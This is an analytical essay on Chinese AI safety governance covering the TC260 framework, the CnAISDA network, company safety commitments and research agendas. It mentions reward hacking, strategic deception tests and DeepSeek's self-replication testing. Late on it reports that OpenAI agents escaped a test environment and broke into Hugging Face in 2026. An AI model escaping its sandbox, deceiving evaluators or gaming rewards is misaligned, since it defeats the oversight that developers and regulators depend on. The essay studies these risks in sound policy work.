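Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. The expert committee's ethical norms weren't binding either, but TC260, unlike the committee, writes technical standards for the CAC, which regulates companies. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice.

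The first results had little to do with frontier risk. Sheehan and Singer report that by late 2025 the authorities had put standards into effect, including some on labeling AI-generated content. In September 2025, TC260 also issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, including cyberattacks and tampering with models. It sets out four levels of severity and procedures for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think the guide's structure could support rules on catastrophic risk, but they recommend that regulators make companies test for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that existing rules don't require this.

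Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report on the new version, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology center, which helped draft that version. Wang said China still lacks regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an approach that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

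The government has moved faster on agents. The CAC and other agencies issued their joint guidelines in May 2026, four months before 3.0. The Straits Times reports that the agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers more to an agent misbehaving during a task than to an AI seizing power, but the required ability to block an agent and recover from its actions would help in both cases.

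The guidelines are also meant to get more people using agents. According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, they aim to carry out the State Council's "AI+" program and promote the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. Wider use makes it harder to keep the final decision with users, as the guidelines require. People use agents largely to avoid approving every step, and someone who delegates a long task may not notice an important decision until the agent has acted on it.

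## China's AI safety institutes and company safety commitments

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, in November 2023. In the summer of 2024, while TC260 was preparing its first list of AI's dangers, institutions in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's equivalent. Seventeen Chinese companies signed an industry alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. A Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions, with no power to test anyone's models. Many of the organizations involved had also worked on AI ethics in 2019.

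### Rival institutes in 2024

In June 2024, panelists at BAAI's conference said they would welcome a Chinese AI safety institute, and Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. Singer and colleagues describe the months of rumors and rival bids that followed. Groups set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's national institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions a site, online by September, that used the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted but listed no people or organizations.

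That September, Zeng used a very similar name in a speech at the United Nations. On a slide, he presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He seems to have known it five months before the network launched, and may have helped choose it. But in early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China hadn't announced its institute.

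The delay may be why China had no seat at the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, held in San Francisco that month. China wasn't among the network's ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina reports several guesses about the reason. Chinese agencies may have been slow to agree, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that then wasn't invited.

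Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) also dates from September 2024. It works like a safety institute for the city and appears to evaluate Chinese models. A similarly named group had started in Shanghai in July. Neither was on CnAISDA's list of members. Singer and colleagues think the network form let the government avoid choosing one institute over the others, and leaving out two obvious candidates would fit that explanation. CnAISDA does list Zeng among its experts, and his other employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is a member.

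Of all the new bodies, the Beijing institute has the clearest connection to the ethics work, because Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, runs it. Its set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench, covers AI agents, robots and scientific uses of AI, as well as catastrophic and existential risks, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Zeng also still works with some of his earlier partners. The contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* include Zeng, for the Beijing institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, with whom he wrote about cooperation in AI ethics in 2020. Their move from ethics to safety is decent evidence that the ethics work made the shift easier.

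### CnAISDA's members

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan introduced it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Andrew Yao gave the keynote. Half of its eight members had led or endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

| Member | Known link to the ethics work of 2019 |
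|---|---|
| BAAI | Led the release of the Beijing AI Principles |
| Tsinghua University | Endorsed them |
| Peking University | Endorsed them |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Endorsed them; employs Zeng Yi |
| CAICT | Is the secretariat of the alliance that drafted the 2019 industry pledge |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None as an institution; its director, Zhou Bowen, was on the expert committee |
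| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None; Andrew Yao leads it |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | None |

Five of the eight members have an institutional link to earlier ethics work, but three of those, Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would probably belong to any national network on AI. The three members without a link are more informative, because they show that a record in ethics wasn't a condition of entry. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member, since it had been a small player in international AI policy. They suggest that it might provide support services, as it does for industry associations, or represent development interests. In 2025 CCID published a study of AI's ethical risks that covered loss of control, so it may have had more interest in the subject than its record suggested.

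CnAISDA is a network centered on Tsinghua, and its listed address and phone number are at the university. At its launch it named ten experts but no director. Three of the ten, Xue, Zeng and Zhou, were among the seven original members of the expert committee.

### Who backs it, and what it can do

Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", without naming an agency. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Later events make this more likely. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up to their paper, reports that an official from the commission publicly confirmed the government's backing. Huo Fupeng, who heads one of the commission's centers, also spoke at CnAISDA's main event in July 2025.

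Scientists and scholars from the ethics bodies joined the network, but if the commission is its patron, its official support didn't come from MOST, the ministry that ran the 2019 ethics work. This would fit Sheehan's account, in which the commission took on a coordinating role in AI while MOST withdrew from domestic rulemaking.

CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for a foreign audience. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

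Several members can test models, but the network gave them no new authority to do so. This still seemed true in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues called Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds advanced models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

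### Fu Ying

Fu was CnAISDA's main public champion, although its website didn't mention her. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019 she also led the development of a set of AI principles, separate from those of BAAI and the expert committee. They included the idea that AI should be safe/secure and controllable.

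Fu's principles show that she had been trying to write rules for AI for six years before she presented the network in Paris. But the State Council had used almost the same words in its 2017 plan, so they don't show that she was already thinking about catastrophe. She had spent her career in diplomacy, and her center's dialogues with Americans more plausibly led to CnAISDA than the principles did.

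In an op-ed for the *South China Morning Post* on February 12, 2025, Fu argued that the major AI powers should make room to work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that releasing increasingly powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but thought their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her argument is reasonable for flaws that can be fixed, but weaker against someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, the problem TC260 raised a year and a half later.

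### What CnAISDA did in 2025 and 2026

The network's founding document is more explicit about frontier risk than any of the 2019 ethics texts. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also calls for countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. This attention to frontier risk was somewhat unusual by then, since France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

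Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously China's leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. On July 26, CnAISDA hosted a plenary session with four Turing Award winners (Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson) and released a revised version of the company commitments there. Other sessions covered AI agents and ways to verify international agreements. AI Frontiers concluded that the network was still mainly a platform for engagement rather than the supervision system the Party had called for in 2024.

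Diplomacy also became harder in March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed institutions. The listing gives American organizations a reason to avoid technical work with BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founders, although it doesn't forbid conversation.

In 2026 some of CnAISDA's experts gained a role in domestic standards, though not through the network itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new group, apparently under TC260, chaired by Zhou Bowen, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the computer emergency response center, a police research institute and a state body that tests information security. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing each other's test results. This standards role may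 matter more than anything CnAISDA has done under its own name, because companies can't ignore standards as easily as conference statements. But Zhou also heads a state-backed laboratory, which explains his appointment at least as well as his time on the expert committee does.

CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on testing and standards on July 18, 2026, with more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports that Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. Speakers presented new safety tests and a method for rating the maturity of an organization's safety work. The network still had the same eight members. It said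 it would continue research on evaluation, promote standards and represent China abroad, and did not mention any powers over developers.

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin came away from that year's World AI Conference with different impressions of Chinese safety work. Triolo saw a maturing network in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while Beijing institutions work out which risks to test for. He thought China had largely settled the question of whether it needs dedicated safety institutions. Graylin, who spoke to people at AI companies and close to regulators, found that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities and that regulators still cared mostly about information security. They could both be right, because Triolo was describing the institutes and Graylin was describing the companies and agencies that the institutes would need to influence.

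### From the 2019 pledge to the 2024 commitments

The main attempt to reach the companies came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which dates from 2017 and includes large technology companies and universities. Its secretariat is CAICT, the research academy under MIIT. On May 31, 2019, six days after the Beijing AI Principles, the alliance released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and asked for comments by the end of June. It isn't clear whether the alliance adopted a final version.

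In December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance published a much shorter text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT and other members of the network then presented a revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at CnAISDA's July 2025 plenary.

| | Draft pledge, May 2019 | Commitments, December 2024 | Revised version, July 2025 |
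|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 articles | 6 commitments | 7 commitments |
| Organization | Companies should govern themselves and carry out ethics reviews | A safety team and a named leader | Same |
| Testing | Evaluate safety/security and potential risks | Experts try to break a model before its release or update | Same |
| Bias | No discrimination by race, gender, age and so on | Study bias in new uses such as agents | Not mentioned |
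| Loss of control | People can supervise a system and promptly take over | Study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Abuse of AI shouldn't create new dangers | Not mentioned directly | Assess and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
| Outside check | Society's supervision | Oversight by "all stakeholders" | Same |

The 2019 draft is the strongest of the three on human control. In New America's translation, companies would ensure that people can take over a system promptly, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control". The drafters were probably thinking of something like a malfunctioning vehicle rather than a superintelligence. Still, a promise that people can take over would be more useful in an emergency than a promise to do research. The alliance dropped it from the later texts.

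CAICT announced that the July 2025 revision added content on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. The new sentence on misuse in high-risk scenarios supports the claim about frontier risks, and Zhang and colleagues read it as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But the revision also removed the only reference to loss of human control over AI. This may not have been a policy decision, since the drafters deleted the whole sentence on agents and robots, which also covered bias and discrimination.

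The bigger change since 2019 is that the promises have moved from mostly listing values, such as dignity, fairness and privacy in the draft pledge, to mostly describing what a company should organize, test and disclose. The later texts are closer to foreign practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers from several countries had agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a model becomes too risky without further safeguards. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) is named for this apparent similarity.

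Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) agrees that the two sets of promises overlap on transparency and research, but notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on risk thresholds. This difference is important for catastrophic risk because the Chinese signatories promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines" without saying what a baseline should measure or what happens when a model crosses it. A company could keep this promise by setting a limit on offensive answers.

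### Who signed

The first seventeen signatories were:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance
- **Newer developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI and security companies:** 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Telecom companies:** China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company

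Three well-known developers, Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan, didn't sign. Moonshot's absence looks more important now than it did then because its Kimi models are among China's most capable. JD.com didn't sign either, although it had worked with CAICT on trustworthy AI in 2021 and employed a member of the expert committee. Megvii, the other company with a seat on the committee, did sign.

According to Zhang and colleagues, five more companies signed the July 2025 version. AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. DeepSeek may have lost interest, but its first signature still stood, and CAICT may have been looking mainly for new companies. It's hard to tell because the announcement of the revised text didn't list the signatories.

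### Have companies kept their promises?

CAICT followed up by asking the first signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on matters such as how they had organized their safety teams and which data they used for evaluations. Concordia AI sees this as a sign that CAICT was serious. In its request, CAICT pointed to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged companies to share how they evaluated risk. In July it said it would promote the revised text through disclosure, testing and verification.

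There is much less published evidence of compliance. The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty companies that had made those commitments and twelve with published policies. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the time of the Paris summit, but AI Frontiers found that none of the three had complied as of October 2025.

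Two editions of an index of AI companies' safety practices suggest modest progress since then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, noted that Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, had shared more about how it assesses risk. The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), named five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders can read and challenge these frameworks, though some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits, and the index criticized Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause.

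Some Chinese companies may be doing more safety testing than they publish. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but didn't release the results. Private tests could still lead a company to delay or change a model, but they can't reassure anyone outside the company. Signatories had also promised to share their frontier research with the public.

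CAICT's own tests are a partial substitute. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk, partly because of how often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes the results more critically, reporting that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. All three developers had signed the commitments eleven months earlier. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away.

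Companies took more visible steps in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the offensive cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. ByteDance's department fits the commitment to set up a safety team, though it came almost two years after the company's cloud business signed. Moonshot wasn't among the first signatories. Unless it joined later, it took one of the clearest steps without having signed, which makes it hard to credit the commitments with the steps at Zhipu and ByteDance.

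### A habit of self-discipline, or a first step?

On a pessimistic reading, the commitments extended the reliance on self-regulation from AI ethics to frontier risk. The same alliance asked companies to discipline themselves in 2019 and again in 2024, both times without penalties. Many companies have signed, but few have published evaluations so far, which is similar to what MERICS found about corporate ethics in 2021.

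Companies' behavior under binding rules also supports this reading. Graylin's contacts said Chinese developers treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. In 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires or national standards recommend, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. If Chinese developers mostly do what regulators ask of them, a pledge that no regulator backs won't change their behavior much.

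On an optimistic reading, the commitments prepare companies for binding duties. Chinese AI policy has a precedent. The alliance and MOST encouraged companies to carry out ethics reviews, which eventually became a formal procedure under MIIT. The alliance is also close to MIIT. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) lists a former MIIT vice minister as chair of its strategic committee, and a deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department attended the February meeting.

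American companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory for large developers from January 2026. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory too. But most Chinese developers haven't published anything comparable, so regulators would have fewer existing frameworks to build on.

The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better for now. The commitments are a collective promise made under CAICT's guidance, with no penalties, a form that seems to come from the 2019 pledge. Much of their content resembles what foreign companies had promised in Seoul. A first sign of change would be a requirement that signatories publish the "risk baselines" they have all promised to set. CAICT could ask for these without a new law, and outsiders could then see whether any company has a baseline for weapons or loss of control.

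## What Chinese policy research bodies study, from 2020 to 2026

Research agendas show more clearly than the company commitments which dangers Chinese experts consider most serious, because a think tank or laboratory has to choose what to study. In 2020 most Chinese research on AI ethics was about privacy, fairness and responsibility, although a fair amount was already about whether machines might one day displace people. By the end of 2025 several research bodies had published danger thresholds, test results or emergency plans for frontier risk, but they disagreed about how urgent loss of control was.

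### The agenda in 2020

*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a survey in the journal *Engineering*, gives a good picture of the earlier agenda. Its second author is Huang Tiejun of the expert committee. The survey starts with five principles that most AI ethics codes share: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. It takes this list from the comparison of codes by Zeng Yi and two colleagues, but leaves out their complaint that most codes ignored AGI and superintelligence.

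For each principle, Wu and colleagues looked for technology that could put it into practice. For privacy they favored federated learning, which lets several companies train a model together without pooling their users' data. For safety they mostly discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. An attacker might change a picture of a street so that a self-driving car ignores the pedestrians. Engineers can hunt for such inputs by trial and error, or try to prove mathematically that a model behaves correctly on every possible input. Such proofs didn't yet work for large networks.

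The survey ends with three groups of unsolved problems: teaching machines to make ethical decisions, building ethics into software engineering, and getting different disciplines to work together. The first group comes closest to frontier risk. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, so designers could try to reward it for respecting human values. But the system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In this passage, Wu and colleagues cited a survey on AGI safety and wrote about aligning an agent's goals with those of its human partners.

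In 2020 a Chinese agenda already included reward hacking, a central problem of later safety research, under the heading of ethics. The three had self-driving cars, courts and loans in mind, and they didn't connect reward hacking with catastrophe. Huang helped to make that connection in the 2021 paper on AGI.

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, measured what Chinese scholars were writing about. Zhu searched the main Chinese journal database for "AI ethics" and analyzed 262 articles published between 2011 and 2020. Nearly all the search results were from 2019 and 2020, so Chinese academic interest in the subject took off shortly after the first official principles. These were the most common concerns:

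| Concern | Times coded | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Companies collecting personal data |
| Equality | 95 | Online shops charging customers different prices |
| Human agency | 88 | Whether AGI would count as a moral agent |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who is to blame when a driverless car crashes |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, an arms race, deepfakes as propaganda |

Surprisingly, questions about AGI and the singularity, the point at which machines outgrow human understanding, came up almost as often as discrimination (third row), two years before ChatGPT. But the discussion was largely philosophical. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. The articles cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics 37 times and the expert committee's 2019 principles 21 times. In the security category, scholars worried that terrorists might spread deepfakes,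 but Zhu doesn't describe any concern that AI might help terrorists build a weapon.

Zhu's method would have missed much technical work, since an engineer writing about adversarial examples might never use the word "ethics". The sample is good evidence about the ethics literature but not about Chinese AI research as a whole.

The Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, a policy research institute, took a more international view in its review of AI governance in 2019, which contains 44 short articles by 50 experts from China and abroad, according to Lanteigne's *Research summary* (2020). Many of them discussed OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 and what this meant for publishing research that people could misuse. Four OpenAI employees contributed an article on the subject. SHINE's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI* lists the five trends the institute saw in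 AI governance: globalization, securitization, operationalization, marketization and institutionalization.

One of the review's two executive editors was Brian Tse. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces him as the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, which later helped write China's most detailed framework for frontier risk. His role shows that someone who later specialized in frontier risk could take part in a mainstream Chinese governance project in 2020. It doesn't show that ethics work led to safety work, because Tse may have cared about advanced AI before editing the review.

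### Safety as a global public good

At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report it wrote with a group of influential policy advisers. According to Sheehan, the report called on governments to treat the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools, as public goods, and to fund them and share them through an international network of safety institutions.

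Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it's hard to stop anyone from using it. A published test for whether a model deceives its users fits this description well. A company that pays to develop such a test helps its competitors as much as itself, so companies will probably develop too few without public money.

The expert committee's related 2019 principle on inclusivity and sharing was about sharing the benefits of AI, whereas the 2024 report was about sharing protection from AI. The difference matters because giving everyone a safety test makes the world safer, unlike giving everyone a model that can design pathogens.

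*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) identifies a tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of capabilities with security or military implications. Its international group of authors includes Zhao Jing of Tsinghua University and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who also write with Xue Lan. Safety advances can be hard to separate from dangerous capabilities. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent needs questions and answers about nerve agents. The paper also argues that safety requirements shouldn't hinder the use of AI to reduce poverty, and it recommends more research instead of particular policies.

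Chinese officials have since used the phrase more loosely. Graylin and colleagues report that Xi emphasized AI itself as a public good at the July 2026 conference, along with open-source models. This broader usage is popular with developing countries. A United Nations dialogue on AI governance that month received more than 1,500 submissions. Non-government groups put safety first in most of theirs, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. Presenting safety as something rich countries should share is therefore good diplomacy. The risk is that "public good" comes to mean wide access to powerful models, with safety tools as an afterthought.

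### Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds and tests

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out a procedure that a developer could follow, whereas the standards committee TC260 lists dangers and general countermeasures. Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework sets two thresholds for each type of risk, a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

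The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers can assess how close a model is to that line with existing sets of test questions, including WMDP-Bio on hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench on biology research. They should predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

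The framework addresses two weaknesses of China's ethics review rules, which depend heavily on a system's intended use and don't require tests for dangerous capabilities. But its thresholds are hard to apply. A model may answer biology questions well, yet a novice using it may still fail in the laboratory. The developer also has to decide what score is too high, and usually has a strong interest in the answer. The framework is voluntary, and its publishers hoped other developers would follow its example.

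The two organizations also tested Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks. AI Frontiers considers this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception, AI systems that do their own research, or the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks and methods were getting closer to those in American and British evaluations. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. However, in October 2025 AI Frontiers found Chinese work on evaluation and safeguards much less developed than American and British work.

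The laboratory's use of foreign methods suggests that it took up frontier risk mainly from international safety research, not from the ethics work. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had been on the expert committee, but the thresholds draw little on the committee's principles.

Later in 2025, researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published PACEbench, a test of AI models' hacking ability. According to Concordia AI, the researchers thought earlier tests were too easy or artificial, so they built networks with several computers, uncertain targets and working defenses. Seven leading models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse on the complex networks, and none got past defenses such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models didn't yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

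That conclusion was out of date within a year. By July 2026, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. These agents were more capable than the models in the study, so the incident doesn't mean the test was bad, but it does show why a framework needs repeated testing. Zhou's presentation at that month's World AI Conference was about testing models and agents continuously, including how they use tools.

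### How urgent is loss of control?

CAICT, the research academy under MIIT that oversees the company commitments, gives loss of control a fairly low priority. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety that ranks risks by three factors: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarizes the results:

- **High priority:** severe and likely risks that current systems already pose
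- **Medium:** for example, leaks of data from chatbots in some industries, which are likely but less severe
- **Medium to low:** self-aware AGI and loss of control, which would be extremely severe but are unlikely soon
- **Low:** for example, uses of AI that are still at the experimental stage

CAICT takes the danger seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and a regulator with a limited budget has good reasons to start with problems that already exist. But the third factor, technological maturity, is questionable. Immature technology is already less likely to cause harm in the near future, so scoring maturity separately may count the same consideration twice. Immaturity can even be a reason to act early, because controls for a new kind of system may take years to develop. The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026, after which TC260 began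 to treat some of the relevant behavior as an ordinary fault in models.

The report's evidence on self-awareness is weak. It cites a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which could just be an efficient way to exchange data. Its evidence on cyberattacks is much better. In CAICT's tests of fifteen coding models, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. CAICT has therefore put most of its effort into a frontier risk it can measure. Concordia AI was surprised that the report omits chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

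A group of experts at the World Internet Conference was much more worried that same month. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led their report, which had around 40 contributors. They warned that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposed a system centered on the United Nations, with three main parts. Countries would agree on which risks threaten humanity and jointly restrict AI in sensitive areas such as weapons of mass destruction and missiles. They would also share testing tools so that one country could warn the others. If someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency procedures would allow for suspending experiments and withdrawing models.

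The proposal's main advantage is that it would include countries that don't take part in today's international tests of advanced models. Its main difficulty is speed, because UN members would have to agree that an emergency exists before acting together, and the country with the dangerous model might object. It also isn't clear who could make a company stop.

In 2024, the conference published *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences produced with fourteen other Chinese institutions, including CAICT and a police university. Concordia AI finds that the 2025 report puts much more emphasis on frontier safety than the conference's earlier publications. The conference belongs to the CAC, so the report could influence China's main AI regulator. But official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that politicians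 were paying much less attention to it than the experts were.

In an essay from late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls for a comprehensive AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let China's State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous system under strict conditions. This is more practical than an emergency procedure at the UN because the State Council can give orders to Chinese companies, though it would do nothing about foreign ones. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

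### Topics that lasted, appeared and faded

Chinese scholars kept writing about ethics topics after ChatGPT. *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, covers 844 Chinese articles and 598 from the European Union, published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang used a language model to identify the topics in each article, then corrected the results using 78 articles labeled by hand. A larger share of the Chinese articles discussed privacy, fairness and transparency in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019. Chinese scholars also wrote more about "uncontrollability" than European scholars, whose interest in it was fading.

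These results are only suggestive. The language model was least accurate on Chinese articles from 2020 to 2024, the group that matters most here. That period also combines three years before ChatGPT's impact with two years after it. Still, the results don't support the idea that Chinese scholars dropped ethics for frontier risk.

The table compares the ethics research of about 2020 with the later work.

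| Topic | Around 2020 | Later work | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fairness | The most common concerns | More common in ethics journals, but not central to work on frontier risk | Persisted | Zhu; Jiang |
| Human control | Mostly a philosophical question about AGI | Thresholds, tests and plans for stopping a system | Persisted, but more practical | Zhu; Zhang and colleagues |
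| Tricking a model | Altered images that fool a self-driving car | Prompts that get a coding model to produce malware | Persisted | Wu and colleagues; Concordia AI |
| Systems that pursue the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Strategic deception and "alignment resistance" | Persisted | Wu and colleagues; Concordia AI; AI Frontiers |
| Help with biological weapons | Not a main concern | Red lines and proposed international restrictions | Appeared | Zhang and colleagues; Concordia AI |
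| Cyberattacks by AI | Not a main concern | Tests of coding models and hacking ability | Appeared | Concordia AI |
| International emergency plans | Not a main concern | Early warning, suspended experiments and withdrawn models | Appeared | Concordia AI |
| Teaching machines to resolve moral dilemmas | A major research challenge | Little attention in work on frontier risk | Faded | Wu and colleagues |
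| Federated learning | The leading technology for privacy | Little attention in work on frontier risk | Faded | Wu and colleagues |

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier documents are about ethics and most of the later ones are about safety. A topic that seems to have faded may have moved elsewhere, and federated learning may have become ordinary engineering. The new topics are more informative than the ones that faded. Biological weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks are standard subjects in foreign safety research and, unlike loss of control, have no obvious precedent in the ethics literature.

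It's harder to say how fast Chinese research on frontier safety grew. Sheehan describes a clear increase by 2024 but gives no count of papers. Any count would depend heavily on what qualifies as safety research. The 2020 discussion of reward hacking, for example, appeared in a survey on ethics but would probably count as safety research today. A count that begins with papers labeled "safety" would therefore exaggerate the break between the two periods.

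### Agile governance and harmony

Agile governance, the eighth of the 2019 principles, has become a research program. *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, by Xue, Jia and Zhao, starts from the problem that bureaucracies respond badly to uncertainty. It proposes sorting AI risks into types and matching each type to suitable regulatory tools. Zhu has also moved from ethics to this subject. *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance* (Zhu, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as an attempt to limit risk while encouraging innovation.

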